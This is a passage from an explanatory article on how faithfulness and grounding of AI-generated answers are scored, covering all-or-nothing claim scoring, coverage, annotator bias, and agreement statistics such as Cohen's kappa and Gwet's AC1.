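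A system's overall score can hide these errors. If 95% of claims have support and the errors are independent, 36% of 20-claim answers should pass, and this annotator would pass 33%. Those rates are close, but 27% of the answers that passed would contain an unsupported claim, and 18% of those that failed would be fully supported. A benchmark can therefore get the average about right and still be a poor guide to which answers are safe to use. This all assumes that annotators apply the rule as written, which they don't always do.

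Having a second annotator check only the flagged claims reduces false alarms but doesn't catch more errors. If an answer failed only when a second, equally accurate annotator confirmed a flag, 99% of perfect answers would pass. But about half of the answers with one unsupported claim would also pass, because the second annotator would miss some of the errors that the first had caught. To catch more errors, the second annotator also has to read the claims that the first one passed.

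In FACTS Grounding, Jacovi and colleagues compared several prompts for model judges, using answers that already had reference labels. When GPT-4o gave one verdict on the whole answer, it passed 94% of the answers that should have failed and failed only 1% of those that should have passed. When it had to label every sentence, it passed 32% of the bad answers but failed 17% of the good ones. GPT-4o is an old model, but the pattern is what one would expect from checking many claims instead of forming a single impression.

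The newer judges also make many errors. The precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report imply that GPT-5 failed 27% of the answers that people had passed, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 17%. If the judges' error rates were the same for every system, a system whose answers were all fully grounded would score about 78%, so the best score of 74.2% would be close to the maximum. But the rates must vary somewhat, because the same calculation implies that a system with no grounded answers would score about 42%, and two systems on the leaderboard scored less than that. Some of the shortfall could come from answers that the benchmark disqualified for other reasons.

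### The case for strictness

Despite these problems, there is a good argument for the rule when people will act on an answer. Suppose an answer about tamorvil has 20 claims, and 19 are supported, but the last gives the daily dose as 50 mg instead of the source's 5 mg. The share of supported claims is 95%, but the patient could take ten times the right dose. The other 19 claims don't compensate for the error, because the reader doesn't know which claim to ignore. A legal memo has the same weakness if one of its precedents doesn't establish what the memo claims.

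A pass rate is also easy to interpret. If 80% of a system's answers pass and the verdicts are accurate, then four answers in five are fully supported. If we only know that 80% of the claims are supported, that could still be the case, or every answer could have one unsupported claim in five.

Half credit is even harder to interpret. An answer scores 0.5 on weighted recall if every sentence is partly supported, or if half its sentences are fully supported and the rest are made up. A partly supported sentence gets the same half point whether the unsupported part is a minor detail or the claim that a drug caused no serious side effects. Someone deciding whether an answer is safe to use needs to see these differences.

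### Strict and relaxed scores in BioGen

A score can also be strict about partial support without being all-or-nothing for the whole answer. Gupta and colleagues use "strict" in this narrower sense for the task in which systems had to find further evidence for a given sentence. Let P be the abstracts that a system offers as support, F those that experts judged to be fully supporting, and Q those that they judged to be partially supporting. The two scores are then, in essence:

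strict precision = |P ∩ F| / |P|

relaxed precision = |P ∩ (F ∪ Q)| / |P|

The vertical bars stand for the number of abstracts in a set. If a system offers three abstracts, of which one supports the sentence fully, one partially and one not at all, its strict precision is 0.33 and its relaxed precision is 0.67. Giving half credit for the partially supporting abstract would result in a precision of 0.5. Half-credit precision is always midway between strict and relaxed precision when all three use the same denominator.

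In BioGen, however, strict and relaxed precision may have different denominators. The published formula for relaxed precision has a mark on P that the strict formula lacks, and this mark appears to restrict P to abstracts that experts had judged. If so, part of any gap between the two scores would come from unjudged abstracts rather than partial support.

Two systems reached the best relaxed precision, 68.33%, against 55% for the organisers' baseline. Even with full credit for partial support, nearly a third of the abstracts from these two systems didn't count. For recall, the organisers used the opposite of an all-or-nothing rule, giving a sentence a score of 1 if at least one of the system's abstracts was in the relevant set, however many of the others were wrong. They chose this lenient measure because the experts had not judged everything the systems retrieved.

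The effect of strictness is clearest in the other task, where systems wrote cited answers to health questions. Experts marked which sentences an answer needed, and the organisers grouped the sentences from all systems by topic into ten clusters per question. An answer's completeness is the fraction of clusters it covers. The strict version counts only needed sentences with supporting evidence, the lenient version counts all needed sentences, and the relaxed version adds borderline ones.

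| System | Strict | Lenient | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 28.00% | 33.33% | 34.67% |
| uniud, Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | 14.00% | 33.33% | 34.33% |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 searcher | 37.67% | 45.00% | 54.00% |

The first two systems tie when support is ignored, but one scores twice as high as the other when it is required. Small differences between the columns are less meaningful. A stricter standard should never raise a score, but one system got 23% on the strict version and 22% on the lenient one, presumably because the organisers formed new clusters for each version.

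### Severity

The strongest objection to the all-or-nothing rule is that it treats every error alike. An answer that dates the New York subway to "late 1904" fails just like one with a tenfold error in a dose. FACTS Multimodal, a companion benchmark to FACTS Grounding, has an example, although its questions are about images and involve no citations. A model's description of a mural covered all four facts that human annotators considered essential, but it failed because it said the artist's signature was white text in the corner of the mural, when it was black text below the mural.

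One remedy is to weight each claim by the harm an error in it could do. If the dose counts ten times as much as each of the other 19 claims, the tamorvil answer's share falls from 95% to 66%. This is better, but it still averages a dangerous error with harmless facts. A more useful method would be to identify the critical claims first, require full support for all of them, and report the share of the remaining claims that are supported. With three critical claims and p = 0.95, 86% of answers would pass the critical part, whether they had 5 claims in total or 50.

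Experts may disagree about which claims are critical. They should choose them before anyone sees the verdicts, since it is tempting to decide that an error was minor after finding it. The annotators for FACTS Multimodal similarly divided the facts for each question into essential and non-essential ones, but the benchmark uses this division only to check what an answer covers. An answer that contradicts a non-essential fact still fails.

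BioGen measures harm separately from support. Experts marked between 0% and 4.24% of each system's sentences as inappropriate or potentially harmful. The system with the highest rate had supporting citations for 74% of its sentences, while a system with no such sentences had them for only 31%. Ranking these two systems by support, whether scored strictly or not, would put them in the wrong order for a reader who cares mainly about harm.

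### Length and lost detail

Long answers fail more often under all-or-nothing scoring. This is sometimes fair, since a reader who depends on every sentence is more likely to meet an error in a long answer. But the scoring is misleading when used to compare how carefully two systems use their sources, because the system that writes less can score higher with the same error rate per claim.

A word limit reduces this problem. The RAG track allows 400 words and BioGen allows 250, but systems can still write less than the limit or fill the space with vague sentences with few claims. Another option is to draw the same number of claims at random from each answer and apply the strict rule to those. With five claims and p = 0.95, the pass rate is 77% for answers of any length, as long as p doesn't change, but a pass no longer covers the whole answer.

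The rule also discards information, since an answer with one unsupported claim gets the same 0 as an answer with 20. This loss matters more for weaker systems, so strict scoring is a poor way to track their progress. Suppose two systems write 20-claim answers with independent errors, and 95% of claims are supported in one and 96% in the other. To detect the difference equally reliably, a study would need about 1.6 times as many answers with strict scores as with the share of supported claims. If the figures were 80% and 82%, it would need about 14 times as many, because only 1% to 2% of answers would pass in either system.

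The remedy is to report both the all-or-nothing score and the share of claims that are supported, which requires no extra annotation if annotators have judged every claim. Letting them stop at the first unsupported claim, when the answer has already failed, saves time, but nobody can calculate the share afterwards. Keeping the verdict on each claim also lets researchers examine agreement on claims as well as on whole answers, since the two can differ.

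### Saying little

If the all-or-nothing rule is taken literally, an answer with no claims passes because it contains nothing that could fail. A system could get a perfect score by replying "I don't know" to every question. Scoring by the share of supported claims has a related weakness, since an answer with a single safe claim can score 100%.

Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much this matters. The test used Formula 1 racing, where timing data make it possible to list every fact a good explanation of a tactical decision should include. Models received the data for a decision, such as a pit stop, and explained it in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A program measured precision (the share of claims that were supported) and coverage (the fraction of the listed facts the model stated correctly). The models worked from data, without citations, but the test still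 judges whether the source supports each claim.

In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models but the lowest combined score for precision and coverage, while claude-sonnet-4-6 had the lowest precision and the highest combined score. Santillana didn't apply the strict rule, but the last column of the table estimates its effect using pⁿ and the average number of claims.

| Language and model | Precision | Claims per answer | Coverage | Estimated strict pass rate |
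|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, grok-4.3 | 88.7% | 4.3 | 46.2% | 60% |
| Portuguese, claude-sonnet-4-6 | 81.5% | 11.7 | 84.4% | 9% |
| English, grok-4.3 | 87.8% | 8.9 | 83.8% | 31% |
| English, gemini-2.5-pro | 82.4% | 5.2 | 46.9% | 37% |

These rough estimates suggest that the strict rule favors answers with few claims much more than scoring by precision does. In English, gemini-2.5-pro would pass more often than grok-4.3 despite being less precise and covering far fewer facts.

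The reversal Santillana emphasises, in which the most precise model comes last, happened only in Portuguese. In English, grok-4.3 had the best combined score, so saying little isn't a fixed trait of that model. The test also used no human judges, and the program's scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of a separate LLM judge. Still, when Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete.

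When the prompt told five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of them improved. But short answers can still be complete. Small models that Santillana had trained for the task made 5.6 claims per answer, with about 99% precision and 97% coverage. This is an easy case, because their training texts stated exactly the kinds of facts the test counted, but it shows why it's better to measure coverage than length.

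Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, found a similar gap when two AI agents answered questions about simulated workplace emails. An LLM judge gave them 0.88 to 0.93 for faithfulness but only 0.41 to 0.67 for completeness. On the emails of a cloud software team, the agents differed mainly in completeness, at 0.67 and 0.45, which their faithfulness scores of 0.90 and 0.88 would not have shown on their own.

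FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive answers. In its example, a user asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a document, and the bad answer says only that wind is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too", which is grounded but useless. In the first version, an answer failed if all three judges agreed that it didn't address the request. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the top two systems, which had been only 0.2 points apart. The filter removes the worst cases, but an answer that covers half of what the user needed could easily pass.

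Measuring coverage directly is more demanding. The RAG track measures it with "nuggets", short statements of what a good answer should contain, some of which are labelled vital. Its main score counts only the vital nuggets that an answer states in full. In an example about sport, an answer fully states one of three vital nuggets and partly states the other two, so it scores 0.33. Half credit for the two partly stated nuggets would raise the score to 0.67, so the result again depends on whether scoring is strict or partial.

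Coverage scores also depend on how complete the list of facts is. A complete list is possible for a Formula 1 pit stop but not for most questions. BioGen builds its list from the answers that the competing systems submitted, so a system isn't penalized for omitting a fact that all the others omitted too.

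## Whether annotators follow the all-or-nothing rule

The all-or-nothing rule is easy to apply when each claim has its own verdict, but many datasets have only one label for each text. Researchers who use these datasets assume that "faithful" means every sentence had support. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias*, mostly on summaries. They suspected that annotators form an overall impression and label a text faithful if most of it is right.

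### Comparing the minimum with the mean

Zhang and colleagues' datasets had no labels for individual sentences, so they had five fairly small LLM judges score each sentence 1 (supported) or 0 (not supported). They combined the scores for each text in two ways, by the minimum (the strict rule) and by the mean (the share of supported sentences), and checked which correlated better with the original label.

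If annotators follow the strict rule and the judges make no mistakes, the minimum matches the label exactly and has a correlation of 1. The mean does worse, but often not by much. For texts with n sentences, each supported with probability p independently of the others, its correlation with the label is

√[n·pⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹)]

With three sentences and p = 0.9, this is 0.95. The test therefore has to detect a small difference, which errors by the judges can reverse. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported sentences, a fully supported text with ten sentences has a 40% chance of a minimum of 0, while its mean falls only to about 0.95. Judge errors could therefore make the mean outperform the minimum even if every annotator applies the all-or-nothing rule.

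Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and calculated how high the judges' error rate would have to be for strict annotators to produce the same result. To estimate the actual error rates, one of them labelled every sentence in 25 texts per dataset without seeing the judges' verdicts. On AggreFact-CNN the required rate was 17.5%, and the estimates ranged from 12.2% to 15.9%. On AggreFact-Other the required rate was 32.2%, and the estimates ranged from 14.3% to 28.6%. On the other two datasets, no error rate below 50% would have produced the same result.

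The estimates are less clearly below the limits than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues write that the 95% confidence intervals also stay below the limits, but in their appendix the upper ends of the AggreFact-CNN intervals range from 22% to 26%, above the limit for all five judges. The AggreFact-Other estimates are based on only 28 usable sentences, and three of the five intervals cross the limit. The calculation also assumes that judges miss errors as often as they raise false alarms, which is questionable because the prompt told them to fail a sentence when in doubt.

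These were the results, including an audit described below:

| Dataset | Judges for which the mean won | Mean's correlation minus minimum's | Passed texts flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences that proved unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 3 of 5 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 5 of 5 | 0.03 to 0.11 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
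| DiverSumm (mostly longer summaries) | 3 of 5 | −0.06 to 0.14 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (news summaries) | 5 of 5 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Two datasets appear to give clear evidence of averaging, and two give weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that even the weak results are compatible with a large bias. In a simulation with a perfect judge, some annotators passed any text with at least half its sentences supported. When these annotators supplied 60% of the labels on AggreFact-CNN, the mean's lead in correlation was only 0.03. When they supplied 40% on DiverSumm, the two correlations were equal. The simulation shows that a small gap can't rule out the bias, but not that the bias is present.

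### Where the labels came from

The clearest result, on HaluEval, doesn't concern human annotators, because nobody judged the summaries that Zhang and colleagues used. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 news articles, counted the summary that came with each article as correct, and had ChatGPT write a false version. They hired 30 people to label hallucinations, but only in a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT replies to general requests. Zhang and colleagues describe this procedure correctly in their appendix, yet they treat the labels as human judgements in the main text.

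The 24 unsupported sentences in the audit are faults in the original summaries, not the result of lenient annotation. They are unsurprising because few of the BBC journalists' own summaries were faithful to their articles. HaluEval was the only dataset large enough to make the gaps statistically clear.

AggreFact-Other has a different problem, which is that many of its "sentences" are not real sentences. Its items come from a collection in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), in which people had labelled errors sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues kept the 644 items that their software split into at least two sentences, including 357 from ExpertQA. In the hand-labelled sample, 54% of the resulting pieces were fragments or otherwise unclear. Once these were removed, only 4% of the items contained both supported and unsupported sentences, and the minimum and the mean can differ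 only on such mixed items. The judges rated far more items as mixed, 47%, probably in part because they failed fragments.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the maximum sentence score, which passes a text if any sentence in it has support. On AggreFact-Other, the maximum correlated with the labels better than the mean did for two of the five judges, although no sensible annotator would use that rule. This would be expected if many items consisted of one real sentence and one fragment.

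The remaining two datasets do contain summaries that people judged, but many of the labels were converted from more detailed annotations. For 368 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, annotators had marked individual errors, and the dataset's compilers failed every summary with a relevant error. For 293 of the 563 in DiverSumm, annotators had judged each sentence, and a summary passed only if most annotators found all of it consistent. None of these annotators had to decide whether one bad sentence should fail a whole summary, because the conversion applied that rule afterward. When one of these labels differs from the judges' verdict, the disagreement is therefore about whether particular sentences are consistent.

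Across both datasets, people rated 579 summaries as a whole from 1 to 5, so an overall impression could have influenced those scores. Even for these summaries, the conversion passed only those with the top score, and in one group every annotator had to give that score. Running the test on these 579 alone would be more informative.

### Errors in texts that people had passed

The audit is more convincing than the correlations because a person read the sentences. Zhang and colleagues selected texts that were labelled as passing but in which all five judges had flagged something, and one of the researchers reviewed up to 25 per dataset. One summary stated that Barcelona was six points clear at the top of the league, when the article reported that the team was six games away from the title. An answer from ExpertQA credited research on Andalusian Spanish to a linguist whose name doesn't appear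 in the cited abstract.

Without HaluEval, the audit covers only 44 texts. The reviewer had to label only the sentences the judges had flagged, and so could tell what they had objected to. Some of the confirmed errors aren't claims in any useful sense, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Skipping that line isn't evidence that an annotator averaged over the sentences instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule.

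On AggreFact-CNN, the five judges unanimously flagged 2% of the passed summaries, and about three quarters of those flags were right, so the audit found a real error in about 1.5% of the passed summaries. The true figure is probably higher, since an error counted only if all five small models flagged it. For comparison, the sentence-by-sentence review of 25 random summaries found that 28% contained both supported and unsupported sentences.

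An appendix applies the same test within sentences, and here the labels are human verdicts on the sentences themselves. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 sentences from two summarisation datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, and had a model split each into about five claims. The mean of the claim scores beat the minimum for every judge on both datasets. They report no limit on judge error for this test, and the judges were often wrong. When all five judges agreed that a sentence the annotators had passed contained an unsupported claim, a reviewer confirmed it in only 4 of 10 cases from TofuEval and 5 of 10 from MSumBench.

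In one confirmed case, a sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386. In another, a sentence turned a recommendation to provide land for housing into a settled decision. The five judges had flagged 13.9% and 9.8% of the passed sentences, so if the small samples are representative, around 5% of passed sentences contain an error of this kind. Annotators can apparently miss a wrong detail in a single sentence as well as in a long text.

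Annotators who pass a text containing an error may be averaging, which means they noticed the error and forgave it, or they may be following the all-or-nothing rule exactly and have missed the error. The labels look much the same in both cases. If strict annotators overlook 30% of unsupported sentences, they will pass 30% of the texts with one such sentence, 9% of those with two and 3% of those with three. The pass rate therefore falls gradually as the share of unsupported sentences rises, as it would with averaging. Clearer instructions might stop annotators from forgiving errors, but they won't help annotators notice them.

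Labels can also be too strict. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 1,749 items from 14 datasets. They used language models to pick out 344 doubtful labels, checked those by hand, and judged 117 labels wrong and another 159 items ambiguous. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, supported items rose from 47 to 62 and unsupported ones fell from 47 to 21, with most of the rest ambiguous. The original labels in that sample had therefore been too strict much more often than too lenient.

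This doesn't directly contradict the audit by Zhang and colleagues, which covered only passes. Such an audit can find wrongly passed answers but not wrongly failed ones, so it will make annotators look lenient. Seo and colleagues sampled equal numbers of passes and fails, which gives wrongly failed answers more weight than they have in the full dataset. The evidence shows that some passed answers contain real errors, but it doesn't establish that annotators average over an answer's claims instead of applying the all-or-nothing rule.

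### The same answers judged both ways

A more direct approach is to have the same people judge the same answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *CQA-EVAL* with 100 questions from patients, each with one answer from a physician and two from language models. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each rated 150 answers both ways, with the order of the two methods varied. In the sentence-by-sentence version, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each highlighted within the full answer. They judged whether the content was medically correct, relevant and open about risks. The answers had no cited sources, so the study provides evidence about judging correctness and only indirect evidence about judging whether sources support an answer.

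The table gives agreement between physicians on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sentence ratings have two values because Bologna and colleagues scored them in two ways.

| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

For correctness, one of the two scores used the all-or-nothing rule, failing an answer if any rated sentence was incorrect. The rule itself didn't prevent agreement, partly because almost every sentence passed. Relevance is harder to judge from one sentence because it depends on what the rest of the answer covers. For example, an annotator can't tell from one sentence that the answer lacks a warning about risks. Support is more like correctness, since an annotator can usually judge it by comparing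 one sentence with one source.

Raters scored whole answers more harshly than individual sentences, the opposite of what averaging would produce. The physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when rated as a whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence, while GPT-4's scored 0.92 and 0.98. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters marked the physicians down for being brief. If so, a single label can be too harsh as well as too lenient, because a rater's overall impression depends on length and style as well as errors.

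One result favours rating whole answers over rating individual sentences. When the physicians re-rated six answers at the end of the study, they gave the same correctness rating 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% of the time for sentences. The difference wasn't statistically significant with so few answers.

Bologna and colleagues also found that ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those based on six, so rating only three would save time. Three sentences are enough for estimating the share of correct sentences, but not for all-or-nothing scoring. If one of six sentences is wrong, a random three will miss it half the time, and the answer will pass.

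The idea of judging smaller units came from work on long summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of whole summaries with yes/no verdicts on each clause. On summaries of science fiction stories, judging by clause reduced the standard deviation between annotators from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100. However, the score was the share of supported clauses, so small disagreements barely changed it. If one annotator fails one clause out of 20 and another fails none, their scores are 95 and 100, but under the all-or-nothing rule they would be 0 and 100.

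Annotators can also agree on individual sentences and still miss errors. In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three people check 96 summaries of short stories sentence by sentence, and their agreement was 0.85 on a similar scale. Three of the researchers labelled the same summaries as a whole and initially agreed much less, at 0.27. After discussing their disagreements, however, the researchers had found 43 of the 60 summaries eventually judged unfaithful, while the sentence-by-sentence annotators had found 35. The researchers had more experience as well as the discussion, so the difference can't be attributed to the labelling method alone, but it does show that three people can agree because they all overlooked the same error. One summary, for example, said a man both rejected and insulted the protagonist, when in the story the insult came from his husband.

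### Computing the answer's score

It is therefore better to ask annotators for a verdict on each claim and let a program apply the all-or-nothing rule. Annotators then no longer decide whether to forgive an error. They also have to look at every claim, and their verdicts show which ones failed. These benefits don't depend on averaging bias being real.

When several annotators judge an answer, the result can depend on whether the program takes a majority vote before or after applying the strict rule. Suppose three people each flag a different claim. If the program takes a majority vote on each claim first, every claim passes and so does the answer. If it applies the rule to each person's verdicts first, all three fail the answer. Voting first discards any error that only one person noticed, while applying the rule first lets one false alarm per person fail a good answer. A better option is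 to have someone review every claim that anyone flagged, using the annotator's written reason, and then apply the rule to the settled verdicts. In Subbiah and colleagues' study, a summary failed only if the same sentence had two flags, which may explain some of the errors the annotators missed.

Annotators need a separate question about faults in how claims relate to each other, such as events in the wrong order. They can answer it after checking each claim. If they find such a fault, the answer should fail too, but a good overall impression shouldn't let an answer with an unsupported claim pass.

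Zhang and colleagues warn against judging a checker by its agreement with the labels in existing datasets that have one label per text. The same caution applies to judges that look too harsh, because some of the FACTS Grounding answers that people passed and GPT-5 failed may have contained an unsupported claim. Relabelling a random sample of both passed and failed texts claim by claim would show how often the labels are wrong, and in which direction.

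## Measuring agreement between annotators

Someone who relabels texts claim by claim still needs to know whether another person would give the same verdicts. To test this, studies usually have two or more people independently judge some of the same claims, then calculate an agreement statistic. Agreement does not prove that the verdicts are correct, but if two people give a claim opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong.

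The choice of statistic matters a great deal when most claims are supported. In each of the two invented sets below, annotators A and B both judge 100 claims, passing or flagging each one, and agree on 93.

| | Mostly supported set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the claim | 92 | 46 |
| Only A flags it | 4 | 4 |
| Only B flags it | 3 | 3 |
| Both flag it | 1 | 47 |
| **Percentage agreement** | 93% | 93% |
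| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| **Fleiss' kappa** | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| **Krippendorff's alpha** | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| **Agreement on passed claims** | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| **Agreement on flagged claims** | 0.22 | 0.93 |

### Correcting for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of claims on which two annotators give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the verdicts are random. Two people who each flag a random 5% of claims and pass the rest will agree on 90.5% of them on average.

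Chance-corrected coefficients try to subtract this kind of agreement. Most have the same form:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the annotators agree perfectly, 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate Pₑ.

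**Cohen's kappa**, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, uses each annotator's own habits. If A passes a share p_A of the claims and B passes a share p_B, then

Pₑ = p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B)

In the mostly supported set, A passes 95 claims and B passes 96, so Pₑ is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.914. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.19.

**Fleiss' kappa**, from 1971, works for more than two annotators. It pools everyone's verdicts into one average pass rate p, as an older two-person coefficient called Scott's pi does:

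Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

The observed agreement on a claim is the share of annotator pairs that gave it the same verdict. If two of three annotators pass a claim and the third flags it, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement on that claim is 1/3. Every claim needs the same number of verdicts, but different annotators can judge different claims.

**Krippendorff's alpha** compares disagreements instead of agreements:

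α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two verdicts drawn at random from all those given, regardless of annotator or claim. With n verdicts in total, of which n₁ are passes and n₀ are flags, Dₑ = 2n₁n₀ / [n(n − 1)]. For two annotators and many claims, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha is more useful when some verdicts are missing, because it can use every claim that has at least two verdicts.

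**Gwet's AC1** starts from a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats people as guessing only on some items and estimates how many from how evenly the verdicts are divided. With two labels, the estimated share of guessed items is 4p(1 − p), and half of those guesses should match by luck:

Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

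In the mostly supported set, p is 0.955. Under the AC1 formula, about 17% of claims count as guesses and the expected chance agreement is 8.6%, compared with 91.4% under Cohen's kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.93 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086), or about 0.92. For q labels with average shares π₁ to π_q, the expected chance agreement Pₑ is the sum of πₖ(1 − πₖ) divided by q − 1.

| Statistic | Where the chance figure comes from | Number of annotators | Missing verdicts |
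|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | No correction | Two, or an average over pairs | Leave out the claim or pair |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own rates | Two | Leave out the claim |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled rates | Two or more, same number per claim | Not allowed in the original formula |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, with a correction for small samples | Two or more | Uses claims with at least two verdicts |
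| Gwet's AC1 | Pooled rates, with a ceiling of 0.5 for two labels | Two or more | Extended versions allow them |

When a study has several annotators, researchers sometimes calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair and report the mean. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians, guided by a reference answer, judged whether answers were correct rather than whether a source supported them. Their mean pairwise kappa was 0.612. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the mean may not show that one person disagrees with everybody else.

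The physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and they did so more often on questions they considered difficult. If annotators skip the hard claims, agreement on the remaining ones will be higher than it would have been on all of them, even if the statistic allows missing verdicts. A study should therefore report how often annotators abstained.

### Partial credit for near misses

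With the labels full, partial and no support, a disagreement between full and none is worse than one between full and partial. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives some credit for near misses. With q ordered labels numbered 1 to q, linear weights give a pair of labels j and k a credit of

w = 1 − |j − k| / (q − 1)

Matching labels get 1, neighbouring labels get 0.5 on a three-label scale, and opposite ends get 0. The coefficient applies these credits to both observed and chance agreement. Here is another invented set of 100 claims:

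| | B: full | B: partial | B: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full | 60 | 8 | 1 |
| A: partial | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| A: none | 1 | 2 | 8 |

A and B agree exactly on 78 claims and are one step apart on 20. Unweighted kappa is 0.54. With linear weights, observed agreement rises to 0.88 and chance agreement to 0.68, so weighted kappa is 0.62. Many studies instead use quadratic weights, which count a one-step disagreement as 0.75 rather than 0.5 and raise kappa to 0.71. AC2, the weighted version of AC1, is 0.80 with linear weights. All these values come from the same verdicts, so "weighted agreement was 0.71" means little unless the paper names the coefficient and the weights.

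Weights should also match how the labels count in the score. Linear weights treat the step from full to partial support as equal to the step from partial to none, which suits the half-credit scores used at TREC. Under the all-or-nothing rule, only the step between full and partial matters, so "partial" and "none" can be merged before calculating agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.61 here. Labels such as BioGen's "contradicting" and "irrelevant" have no obvious order, so leaving them unweighted is safer.

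### Why kappa falls when errors are rare

In the mostly supported set, chance agreement is 91.4%, and the annotators achieved only 1.6 of the remaining 8.6 percentage points. In the mixed set, chance agreement is 50%, and they achieved 43 of the remaining 50 points. The same seven disagreements therefore reduce chance-corrected agreement far more when nearly every claim belongs to one category.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made this effect widely known. The paper describes a second paradox, in which kappa can rise when annotators differ more in how often they use a label. If A had made all seven one-sided flags in the mostly supported set, A would have flagged eight claims and B only one, but Cohen's kappa would have risen from 0.19 to 0.21. Fleiss' kappa and alpha would have stayed at 0.19 because they pool the two annotators' verdicts.

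In a companion paper, the two researchers recommended reporting agreement separately for each category. For flagged claims, the formula is

agreement on flags = 2d / (2d + b + c)

where d is the number of claims that both annotators flag, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags. In the mostly supported set this is 2 / (2 + 4 + 3) = 0.22. A and B flagged eight different claims between them and agreed on just one. Agreement on passes was 0.96, but anyone would expect that when 95% of verdicts are passes.

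### The dispute over AC1

Supporters of AC1 argue that a coefficient shouldn't be close to zero when two people agree on 93% of items. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) tested both coefficients on clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients, and found that AC1 was more stable than kappa and less affected by how common each disorder was. Gwet was one of the paper's four authors, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic, which shows that AC1 stays high when one category is rare.

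Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that the two coefficients measure different things. For the same percentage agreement, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the categories become more unequal in frequency. When two people's verdicts are unrelated, kappa is 0 but AC1 may not be. For the two people who each flagged a random 5% of claims, kappa is 0 and AC1 is about 0.90.

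This is a serious weakness in faithfulness annotation, where the rare claims are the ones that matter. An AC1 of 0.90 could come from two careful annotators who find the same errors or from two who find no errors in common. Kappa differs between these cases, but it doesn't measure skill alone, because it can change with the claims even when the annotators stay the same. In the table below, each annotator wrongly flags 2% of supported claims and misses 30% of unsupported ones, and their mistakes are independent.

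| Unsupported claims | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 94% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 77% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

As the share of unsupported claims falls from 20% to 1%, the same annotators' kappa drops sharply while their AC1 rises. Agreement on flags also depends on how common errors are, because when they are very rare, most flags are false alarms, and two people seldom raise the same false alarm. Comparing coefficients from two studies therefore requires checking how many claims were flagged in each. Whatever the cause, low agreement on flags when errors are rare is a problem for anyone who wants to use the flags, and a high AC1 does not fix it.

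### Four sets of verdicts from 2026

*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces software for building and testing RAG systems, shows the prevalence effect within a single study. Two people independently judged whether each passage retrieved for 90 questions was useful and whether the passages supported each of 383 statements from the answers. The questions were about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Many passages were judged useful and many were not, but few statements were judged unsupported.

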